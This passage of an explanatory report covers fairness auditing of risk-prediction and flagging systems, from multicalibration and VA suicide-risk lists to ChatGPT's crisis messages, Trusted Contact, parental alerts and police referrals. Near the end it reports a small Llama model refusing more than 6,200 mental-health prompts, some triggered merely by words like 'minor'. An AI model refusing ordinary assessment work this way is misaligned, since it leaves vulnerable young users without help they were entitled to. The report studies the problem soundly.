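The number of comparisons grows quickly when groups overlap. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, and three measures for each make 120 results. Josselyn and colleagues' mental health test set had twelve Black patients, so splitting them by sex would leave about six in each group.

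Overlapping groups, such as Black women, are still worth checking. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* audited models at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Comparisons by race alone gave mixed results. In the largest sample, 1.2 million outpatients, the model worked better for white men than for white or Hispanic women on every measure, and positive predictive value was higher for Black men than for Black women. The researchers concluded that sex accounted for most of these differences. These models predicted attempts, so training on attempts instead of deaths doesn't by itself make predictions more accurate for women.

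### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for each race and each sex but wrong for every combination of the two. Suppose 400 people all have a score of 0.3, with 100 in each cell of this table:

| Actual risk | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Both groups | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An audit by race or by sex would find nothing wrong. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration in every group on a long list, including overlapping ones. For every group g on the list and every score s:

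|P(outcome | in group g, score = s) − s| ≤ α

Here α is the largest error the auditor will accept. To meet the standard, an algorithm searches for a group and a score where the error is larger than α, and changes those people's scores to match their actual rate. It then searches again, because the correction may have worsened the calibration of an overlapping group.

The process has to end, because each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores by the share of people moved times the square of the change. Moving the men in group A from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The squared error can't go below zero, so an algorithm that ignores very small groups can make only a limited number of corrections.

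Rare outcomes make multicalibration much harder to use. With a tolerance of 0.02, a model could give every VA patient a score of zero and pass, because the average monthly risk is only 0.00003. The tolerance would have to be relative, for example within 20 per cent of the true risk, but there would be too few cases to measure that. About 41 flagged VA patients a year died by suicide, so dividing flagged patients into 20 groups would leave about two deaths a year in each. Correcting scores to match these counts would mostly fit them to chance.

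Multicalibration is more practical for missed appointments, where even fairly small groups have hundreds of cases. Like ordinary calibration, it depends on an accurate label and does not equalise error rates.

### One ranked list or several

If staff can make only a fixed number of calls, an extra call to one group means one fewer for another. A single ranked list works like a single threshold. It finds the most cases when scores are calibrated in every group, but if the scores understate a group's risk, that group gets too few calls.

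Harris and colleagues ranked all VA patients together, but the VA flags the top 0.1 per cent at each of 141 facilities. Suppose two facilities have 40,000 patients each, so each flags 40. One has 70 patients at very high risk and the other has 10. A shared list would flag all 80. Separate lists would miss 30 of the very high-risk patients at the first facility and flag 30 lower-risk patients at the second. If one ethnic group mostly uses the first facility, an audit will find lower sensitivity for that group even if every score is correct. Sharing staff between facilities would help with this problem, but improving the scores would not.

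Reserving some places for an underserved group may mean missing only a few more of the people who go on to die. Before the programme began, about 25 in 10,000 veterans in the top 0.1 per cent of predicted risk died by suicide within six months, compared with 18 in 10,000 in the next 0.2 per cent. Moving 1,000 places from the higher tier to the lower one would therefore flag about 0.7 fewer people who die by suicide in that period. Reserving places in this way works only near the cut-off, and only if the model can rank people within the group.

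A longer list would help every group. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* reports that the best cut-off generally moved from the top 0.1 per cent to the top 1 per cent when sensitivity was valued ten times as much as positive predictive value, at least for the more precise models. At the VA, that would mean about 63,000 flags a month instead of 6,300. The developers of REACH VET estimated that the top 5 per cent of patients account for 24 per cent of suicides, but including them all would mean about 314,000 flags a month.

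### Area-wide outreach

Another option is to offer help to everyone in a neighbourhood or clinic. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, compared this with individual targeting for teams that go door to door to help tenants avoid eviction. In their model, visiting the next property in a neighbourhood costs 1 unit and moving to another neighbourhood costs more. They measured the efficiency of area-wide outreach as:

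RENT = evictions reached by visiting everyone / evictions reached by targeting

Both methods have the same budget, so a value below 1 favours targeting. With data from St. Louis, targeting did better in almost every comparison. In the city, 7.8 per cent of high-risk properties had an eviction, compared with 0.8 per cent of the rest. About 7.5 per cent of properties were high-risk, so visiting every property would find an eviction at about 1.3 per cent of them. Targeting finds six times as many per visit, so it is the better choice unless each targeted visit costs more than six times as much.

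Area-wide outreach did about as well or better only in the surrounding county, and only when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods was very expensive and the team had to visit the riskiest properties first. Mashiat and colleagues found this surprising because St. Louis is highly segregated and they had expected the risk to be more concentrated.

Mashiat and colleagues also describe earlier research that reached different conclusions. In a mathematical model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, individual targeting is the better choice only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is large. Mashiat and colleagues object that this model counts the cost of finding people only for targeted programmes, and assumes that area-wide programmes can already leave out the best-off. Perdomo and colleagues found that predicting each pupil's risk of dropping out did not improve results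 compared with targeting more broadly. Schools already have their pupils in one place, so helping a whole class may cost little more than helping a few of its members.

Area-wide outreach saves no travel when the alternative is a phone call, so it makes sense mainly when it is much cheaper per person, as with letters or a mobile clinic. It can also make sense when the model misses most of the people in need, because even perfect help for those it flags would then achieve little. If REACH VET had prevented every death among the patients it flagged in 2018, it would have prevented 3.4 a month. A measure that reached all VA patients and reduced suicides by 2 per cent would have prevented 3.6 a month, though it is uncertain whether any affordable measure could do that.

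Area-wide outreach also reaches people whose records are too poor for a reliable score. The model in Coley's audit ranked American Indian and Alaska Native patients little better than chance, so a clinic would lose little by ignoring their scores and offering help to all of them.

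## AI services that flag their users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, checks far more people for signs of suicide risk than any health system does. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. That is about 160 times the number of patients the VA scores each month. OpenAI's software analyses what users type rather than their medical records, and it also looks for signs of violence.

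A flag can lead to five kinds of action, listed here roughly in order of how much a mistake costs:

| Action | Who learns of the flag | Main cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | The user | An irrelevant message, which may teach the user to ignore later ones |
| Human review | Company staff | A stranger reads private conversations |
| Alert to a friend | An adult the user chose | Embarrassment, or strain on the friendship |
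| Alert to a parent | The parent of a linked teenager | Loss of privacy, and danger if the parent is abusive |
| Police referral | Police, sometimes in another country | Questioning, arrest or detention |

The order won't hold for everyone. A teenager with a violent father may have more to fear from an alert to the father than from a police visit.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

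In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this was about 1.2 million people. If the share has stayed the same, the number is now at least 1.5 million. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

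OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. When something is this rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. Suppose the true share is 0.05 per cent, and the software finds 90 per cent of these users but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 0.145 per cent of users, almost three times the true share. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates behind its estimates, so outsiders can't correct for this.

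A flag can also correctly identify signs of suicidal planning in a user's messages without predicting what the user will do. The weekly share of ChatGPT users with such signs is about 50 times the monthly share of VA patients who die by suicide. The two populations are very different, but most people with these signs are clearly not about to die. Below, a flag counts as true if the signs were present, whatever the user did afterward.

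### A rare outcome in two groups

Suppose a company uses a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate on two groups of a million users each. One group has OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15 per cent, and the other has twice that.

| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Users with signs of planning | 1,500 | 3,000 |
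| True flags | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 9,970 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 21% |
| False flags per true flag | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Most flags are wrong in both groups because so few users show signs of planning. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. At the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.14 per cent for half the flags in the lower-risk group to be right.

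The detector satisfies equalised odds, but the lower-risk group has twice as many false flags for each true one. This follows from Chouldechova's identity, because the odds of the outcome are half as high in that group. To make flags equally reliable without missing more people, the company would have to halve the false positive rate in the lower-risk group, to 0.5 per cent.

The lower-risk group may not have grounds for complaint, because a user with no signs of planning has the same 1 per cent chance of a false flag in either group. The difference between the groups matters more to whoever receives the alert. A parent or police officer has less reason to believe an alert about someone from the lower-risk group, and probably doesn't know that.

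### Helpline messages

The least intrusive response to a flag is for ChatGPT to suggest a helpline. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere. Because nobody else learns of the flag, failing to suggest a helpline to someone who needs it is usually a more serious error than suggesting one to someone who doesn't.

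Common Sense Media measured both missed cases and false alarms. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. ChatGPT offered a helpline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource in 77 per cent of the cases that called for a crisis resource before the launch and 74 per cent after it.

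The results differed widely by condition. ChatGPT named a helpline in 77 per cent of its replies to the suicide and self-harm prompts that needed a crisis resource, but in only 3 per cent for depression, down from 63 per cent before the launch. It never named one for eating disorders, though it usually offered some other resource. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a suicide helpline isn't always the best place to send someone with an eating disorder, but the fall for depression is harder to defend.

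ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none called for one. One needless message does little harm, but Common Sense Media worries that a teenager who gets many will stop reading them. If real conversations produce the same pattern, this burden would fall mostly on young people with ADHD. The test compared topics, not users, so it doesn't establish a gap between people with and without the condition.

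*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports other research in which chatbots were also good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Transluce, an AI research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide, where it is hard to tell a writer from a person in danger.

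### Human review

OpenAI's staff review a conversation before the company alerts a friend, a parent or the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, search for signs of harm. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context, along with any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation.

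Review can remove most false flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the true flags in the two-group example and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ones. In the lower-risk group, 1,215 true flags and about 499 false ones remain, so positive predictive value rises from 12 to 71 per cent. In the higher-risk group it rises from 21 to 83 per cent. Sensitivity falls to 81 per cent in both groups because reviewers reject a tenth of the true flags. The lower-risk group still has about twice as many false flags per true flag as the higher-risk group.

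However, review takes a lot of work. If 10 million people, or 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, signed up for an alert and the software had the same error rates as in the lower-risk group, it would flag about 113,000 of them a week. At five minutes each, reading those conversations would take about 236 full-time staff. OpenAI describes the team that reviews alerts to friends as small. Either few people have signed up, or the software flags a far smaller share of them than in this example, perhaps partly by missing more of those at risk.

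Some evidence suggests that the team is too small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A backlog lowers sensitivity in practice, because an alert that arrives after a suicide attempt is effectively a missed case.

Reviewers may also disagree about what they read. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judging a user's risk is probably no easier than judging a reply, so reviewers' decisions would be an unreliable label for an audit.

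Errors can also carry over between conversations. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries that give ChatGPT context from earlier chats, and they averaged a fairly good 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A summary that recorded a user's short story as a confession could still affect how the system treats that user later.

Human review reduces users' privacy because a stranger reads their conversations. OpenAI already uses human readers for other purposes. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes contractors who rate the chatbot's replies. They don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's history, which sometimes shows where the person may live. Safety review is separate from this work, but it involves especially private conversations, and most people flagged by mistake will never know that someone read theirs.

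### Trusted Contact

Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose a person whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be at risk of self-harm. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI sets out the steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. The contact gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Without an acceptance, the feature stays off.
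3. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

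The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

These steps make a false alert less harmful, because the user has agreed to the alerts and chosen who gets them, and the message reveals little. But the user gets the warning in step 3 before anyone has reviewed the flag. At the error rates used above, about 10,000 of a million enrolled users would get a mistaken warning, though only about 500 of their contacts would get a mistaken message. Some of the users warned by mistake might be less open with ChatGPT afterwards, or turn the feature off.

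The larger fairness problem is probably who signs up. OpenAI presents the feature as a way to strengthen social connection, which protects against suicide, but people with nobody to nominate can't use it. Suppose 30 per cent of at-risk users in one group and 10 per cent in another enrol, and the whole process finds 81 per cent of those enrolled in each group. An audit of enrolled users would show equal sensitivity, but a friend would get an alert for 24 per cent of all at-risk users in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. OpenAI's announcement gives neither enrolment figures nor error rates.

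### Parental alerts

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and get an alert when OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025. In July 2026 it added alerts for when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update in *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*, the Indonesian edition of its page on parental controls. OpenAI says fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger should not trigger these alerts. In August it added alerts for eating disorders.

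The best public evidence on missed cases is a test that Common Sense Media published in October 2026. After the August launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a 13-year-old's account linked to a parent. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics, but neither included the time of the conversation. No further alerts came as the conversations continued.

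On this account, the system sent two alerts for 251 serious prompts, one for each of the two main topics. This does not mean that it missed 99 per cent of cases, because an alert is about a teenager rather than a single prompt, and a parent who has already heard that their child may be suicidal doesn't need an alert for every later prompt. An earlier round on a different account is more worrying, because its two alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

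A separate experiment is stronger evidence of missed cases. Testers created more than a dozen accounts, each linked to a parent, and played four teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. None of the conversations led to an alert, though they were explicit from the first few exchanges. They lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It also said linking two accounts can take several hours because it has to check that the adult is the parent. Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

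The first objection doesn't explain the result for the 450 prompts, which testers sent after the August launch. The second is more serious, because Common Sense Media found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours, the approximate minimum that OpenAI gave, though others had been linked for longer. If all 13 accounts had been linked long enough, getting no alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 25 per cent. If only six had, the upper limit would be about 46 per cent, which would still be poor for disclosures this explicit.

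Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This is plausible but not proven. The accounts that produced alerts had paid subscriptions, while the new accounts were free, so the subscription could explain the difference instead. No evidence shows that it does, but this would be easy to test. If it does, that would matter for fairness because poorer families are less likely to pay for a subscription.

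A later test suggests the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the test, in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children in crisis. In almost all cases, no parent got a notification. Oregon sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety.

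Faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media found that mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure of the same kind. Those apps have far fewer users, and a larger share of them are probably in distress, so the apps' flags should be right more often.

The system misses many teenagers. Parents get no alerts unless their account is linked to their teenager's, and either the parent or the teenager may have reasons not to link. The system can also miss teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI says it may use signals such as topics and times of use to estimate who is under 18. But when testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13.

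A correct alert can also do harm. Amara, one of the invented teenagers, was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and a tester wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to him would still count as a success when measuring sensitivity. An auditor would have to find out what happened after each alert and compare the outcomes across groups in which conflict at home is more or less common.

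### Monitoring software in schools

American schools have used similar software for longer, and their records include some of the few public figures on false alarms. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, scans what pupils write in their school accounts and alerts staff to possible self-harm or violence. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which had received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts non-issues, and more than 200 of those false alarms came from homework.

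If about a third of the alerts were useful, that is a higher share than the 12 per cent in the example above. But officials decided which alerts were useful, and nobody checked the pupils whom the software didn't flag, so the records can't be used to measure its sensitivity.

LGBTQ pupils have more to lose from such alerts. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, 29 per cent of them said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The share who were outed themselves must be lower, since the figure includes pupils who only knew someone who was. A pupil who writes about being gay and unhappy can lose control over who knows they are gay, whether or not the flag was right about self-harm. Equal false positive rates would therefore not make the software equally harmful to these pupils and their classmates.

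### Police referrals

OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not mentioned all three of a target, a method and a time. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company disclosed the total for July to September but did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so the total is about one referral for every five million users.

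OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators got only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

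The case shows how hard it is to label a referral as right or wrong. The arrest may have stopped the man from killing his son, in which case it also prevented the outcome that would have proved the flag correct. Or the flag may have been false, and he spent almost two months in custody because of it. A conviction would not settle whether the referral was right, because a court would judge what he had already done, not whether he would have killed his son.

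Missed referrals can also be disastrous. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected the account of an 18-year-old Canadian in June 2025, and that the company banned her but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. An audit of the automated flags alone would have counted her as a true positive and missed the failure in the later decision about whether to call the police.

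OpenAI told a Canadian minister afterwards that it had changed its referral protocol and would continue to strengthen it. If the changes lower the threshold for a referral, they will probably prevent some violence but also send the police to more people who were only angry or writing fiction. The harm from these visits may be uneven, because an unexpected police visit is more dangerous for some people, including those in a mental health crisis.

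Even complete data on the 200 or so referrals would support only a rough audit, because a group that made up 5 per cent of the total would have about ten referrals.

### What companies publish

No large AI company appears to have published the error rates of its alerts by users' race, disability or language. OpenAI's posts about Trusted Contact and violence don't give overall error rates either. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page does give other counts, including 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data.

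OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The company has also promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, covering violence and how well its safeguards work. But Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to reporting any particular measures, such as referrals by country or the error rates of its age estimates.

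State law requires little more. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. As enacted, it requires operators to report to the state's suicide prevention office each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. New York's law on AI companions requires such procedures but no annual report. Neither law requires operators to report error rates or figures by group.

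A count of referrals is a weak basis for an audit because it mixes true and false flags. In the example, the count for the lower-risk group would be 11,335, which doesn't show that only 1,350 of the flags were correct or that the detector missed another 150 people. A company could also increase its count by sending more needless messages, such as those in ChatGPT's replies about ADHD.

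## Choosing and measuring groups when attributes are not recorded

Many AI companies probably couldn't calculate the error rates of their alerts by race or disability. A hospital usually has each patient's race, sex, age and type of insurance on file, but a chatbot company often knows only a user's language, location, device and age, and the age may be an estimate. Before the company can compare groups, it has to decide which ones matter for a system that reads text, and then find out who belongs to them.

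### Which groups matter when the input is text

The groups most at risk of errors are those whose writing a model is likely to misread, such as people who write in a dialect. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which African American English drew negative stereotypes from language models even when the text didn't mention race. It also cites research in which models answered less accurately when a user's profile described weak English, and often mistook harmless uses of reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs for abuse. A threat detector that made the same mistake would falsely flag gay and transgender users more often.

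Native language can also affect which cases the detector misses, because someone writing in a second language may describe suicidal thoughts in a phrase that was rare in its training data. Teenagers use slang that changes quickly, and they joke about dying. An audit by age also depends on the company's age estimates, which can be wrong.

Disability and mental illness can affect what people write about. Someone with a serious chronic illness may often discuss death without being suicidal. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may describe violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. A risk model could falsely flag both people, and in the second case the flag might lead to police involvement.

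People also differ in how openly they describe distress. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, reports that many apps respond better to an explicit statement such as "I want to cut myself" than to a vague one like "I just want to suffer". Comparing explicit and vague messages is one of the easiest checks for an auditor because it requires no information about the users. If one group tends to hint at distress, this difference may also explain a gap between groups.

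### Depression detection

De Freitas was replying to *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), which studied the Facebook posts of 868 American adults. Half were Black and half white, matched by age and gender, and all had filled in a standard depression questionnaire. White participants with more severe depression used words like "I" and "me" more often, but Black participants' use of these words did not vary with depression. Five topics, including worthlessness and not belonging, showed the same pattern.

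Rai and colleagues then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual severity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

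The model trained on Black participants' posts did no better for them, although the usual remedy for this kind of gap is more data from the neglected group. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the researchers didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

De Freitas thinks the setting is a more likely explanation. Facebook posts are public, and Black users may have more reason to show signs of mental illness only in private conversations. One of the language models in the study was also trained only on books and Wikipedia. If De Freitas is right, the gap could be much smaller for a newer model used on private chats.

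*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) gives this idea some support. The study used transcripts of clinical interviews, which are private and much longer than a Facebook post. An older type of model, fine-tuned on the interviews, identified 71 per cent of the depressed white participants, 46 per cent of the depressed African American participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, did better overall. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of people with and without depression whom it classifies correctly) was 84 per cent for African American participants, 69 per cent for Hispanic participants and 66 per cent for white participants.

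The data behind these figures included only nine depressed African American participants and three depressed Hispanic ones. A model that misses all three Hispanic participants could still have a true sensitivity of up to about 70 per cent for that group. Still, the order of the groups changed completely from one model to the other, so a company can't assume an audit of its old model applies to a new one.

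Junias and colleagues also tried to remove the gaps through training. One method raised sensitivity to at least 98 per cent in all three groups, but it did so by flagging nearly everyone. Balanced accuracy fell to about 57 per cent, which means the model wrongly flagged about 84 per cent of the people without depression.

### Suicidal posts with a different identity

Auditors can also look for bias by keeping a message the same and changing only who seems to have written it. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm disabled" to the start of 1,307 social media posts, most of them about suicide or self-harm. Six models answered every post with each of 15 identities and with no identity stated.

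The worst model recognised a risk of suicide in about half of the posts, and the best in more than 95 per cent. But within each model, recognition rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised identities and majority ones such as white or straight. The models also offered crisis resources about equally often.

The explanation for the distress did change. Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 4.6 per cent of its replies to marginalised writers in one dataset and 8.7 per cent in the other, compared with 0.5 per cent or less for majority identities. For immigrants, the figures were 14 and 34 per cent. In one pair of replies to the same post, "financial worries" became "your immigration status". Fewer than 3 per cent of replies to immigrants offered help specifically for immigrants. Instructions written with a clinician reduced the share of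 replies that attributed the distress to the writer's identity to below 1 per cent across the six models.

An audit of flags alone would have found almost nothing wrong here. Goel and colleagues didn't ask users how they felt about the replies, but a suicidal person who gets a wrong explanation of their distress may well stop reading before they reach the helpline number.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, found larger effects in older models. They added details of gender, ethnicity and age to mental health texts and measured how far eight models' scores moved. On one dataset, a small Llama model's score moved by an average of 14.6 points from a baseline of about 60. Mekky and colleagues describe this as a test of suicide-risk detection, but according to its title, the dataset covers everyday stressors, so the result may not apply to suicidal messages.

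A still smaller Llama model refused more than 6,200 of the prompts, and words such as "minor" and "teenager" could trigger a refusal. In real use, some of the young people whom companies most want to protect would not be assessed. An auditor should therefore count refusals as missed cases instead of dropping them from the data. Goel and colleagues found almost no difference in refusals between identities, but they didn't test age.

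### Eating disorders and body size

Wang and colleagues found their largest gap between groups defined by a characteristic that auditors rarely check. They took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders and paired each with 16 short user profiles that differed in race, gender and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). Three models answered the questions, and another model graded the answers on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging extreme dieting. An answer scored 100 per cent if it had a low risk of every kind of harm.

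Scores were about 15 points higher for users with a low BMI than for those with a high BMI in two of the models, and 25 points higher in the third. White users and women also got safer answers, but those gaps were generally below 5 points. The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, white women.

Some extra caution with very thin users is reasonable, because a low weight can be dangerous in itself. But the questions came from an eating disorder forum, so there was good reason to be concerned about heavier users too. A more serious problem is that the grading model had access to the profiles, so part of the gap could come from it grading answers differently depending on the user's body size. A clinician checked a sample of its grades, but only for answers to questions without a profile, so the check couldn't rule this out.

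### Emergency calls

The closest test for police referrals comes from Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They wrote 15 pairs of imaginary emergency calls in English and Mandarin. In ten pairs, only one version mentioned that someone was Black or had an Islamic name or dress. The other five swapped a man and a woman. Eleven models rated each call on a five-level scale, from no police response needed to the most urgent.

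When the call described violence in progress, the identity made almost no difference, with an average shift of 0.015 of a level. In ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering, the average shift was 0.207, nearly 14 times as large. A company that tests its detector only on obvious threats could therefore miss bias that is common in the borderline cases its reviewers see. Most test cases should be close to the threshold for a flag.

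The direction of the shift also varied. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the rating by 0.39 levels when he left a bag at a subway station, but lowered it by 0.23 levels when he loitered near a monument. The average of the two shifts is only 0.08, which would hide most of the effect.

Gender had about twice as much effect in Mandarin as in English, while race had about twice as much effect in English as in Mandarin. These comparisons are rough because each characteristic had only five scenarios, but they are a good reason to repeat a test in each language a service supports.

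### Voluntary surveys linked to flags

All these tests use invented or altered identities. The most direct way to find out how real users fare is to ask them which groups they belong to. The company invites a random sample of users to answer a few questions about race, disability and so on. It stores the answers separately, under a code that only the auditor can use to link them to flags. It should ask at an ordinary time, because users would take a question about disability right after a crisis warning as part of the response.

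The main error comes from people who don't answer the survey. Users who distrust the company or feel unwell may be less likely to reply, and the detector may also work worst for them. The company can partly test for this because it knows which of the people it invited were flagged. If the detector flagged 1.2 per cent of everyone invited but only 0.7 per cent of those who answered, flagged people were less likely to answer. Equal rates would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out bias, since opposite errors in two groups could cancel out.

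Surveys are much better at measuring false flags than missed cases. Suppose 100,000 people answer and 10,000 of them belong to a minority group. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the group would have about 100 false flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning, the group would include only about 15 such people, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The auditor would also have to identify those 15 among the 10,000.

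### Inference from names and addresses

A company that can't ask users their race may be able to estimate it. The standard method in the United States combines a person's surname with their neighbourhood. The auditor starts with the census share of people with that surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts the odds by how much more likely members of one group are to live in that neighbourhood than members of another. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, so the odds that a user with that surname belongs to group B are 0.4 to 0.6. If people in group B are three times as likely as people in group A to live in the user's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 1.2 to 0.6, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

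Chatbot users may give a nickname and no address, and a location based on an internet connection often covers a whole city. Names reveal little about disability or gender identity. Even where inferring groups from names and addresses works, it puts some people in the wrong group, which usually makes a real gap between groups look smaller.

Suppose 10,000 users are at risk of suicide, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The detector finds 80 per cent of those in group A and 60 per cent of those in group B. The auditor guesses which group each user belongs to, and is wrong for 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B.

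| | Guessed to be in group A | Guessed to be in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in group A | 8,100 | 900 |
| Really in group B | 300 | 700 |
| Found by the detector | 6,660 | 1,140 |
| Measured sensitivity | 79% | 71% |

The real gap is 20 points, but the auditor measures only 8. Most of the people guessed to be in group B are really in group A, because even a small error rate in a large group produces many mistakes. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with who gets flagged, the size of the effect follows a simple rule:

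Measured gap = real gap × (share of A guesses that are right + share of B guesses that are right − 1)

Here the measured gap is 20 × (0.964 + 0.438 − 1) ≈ 8. An auditor who knows how often the guesses are right among at-risk users can reverse the calculation to recover the real gap.

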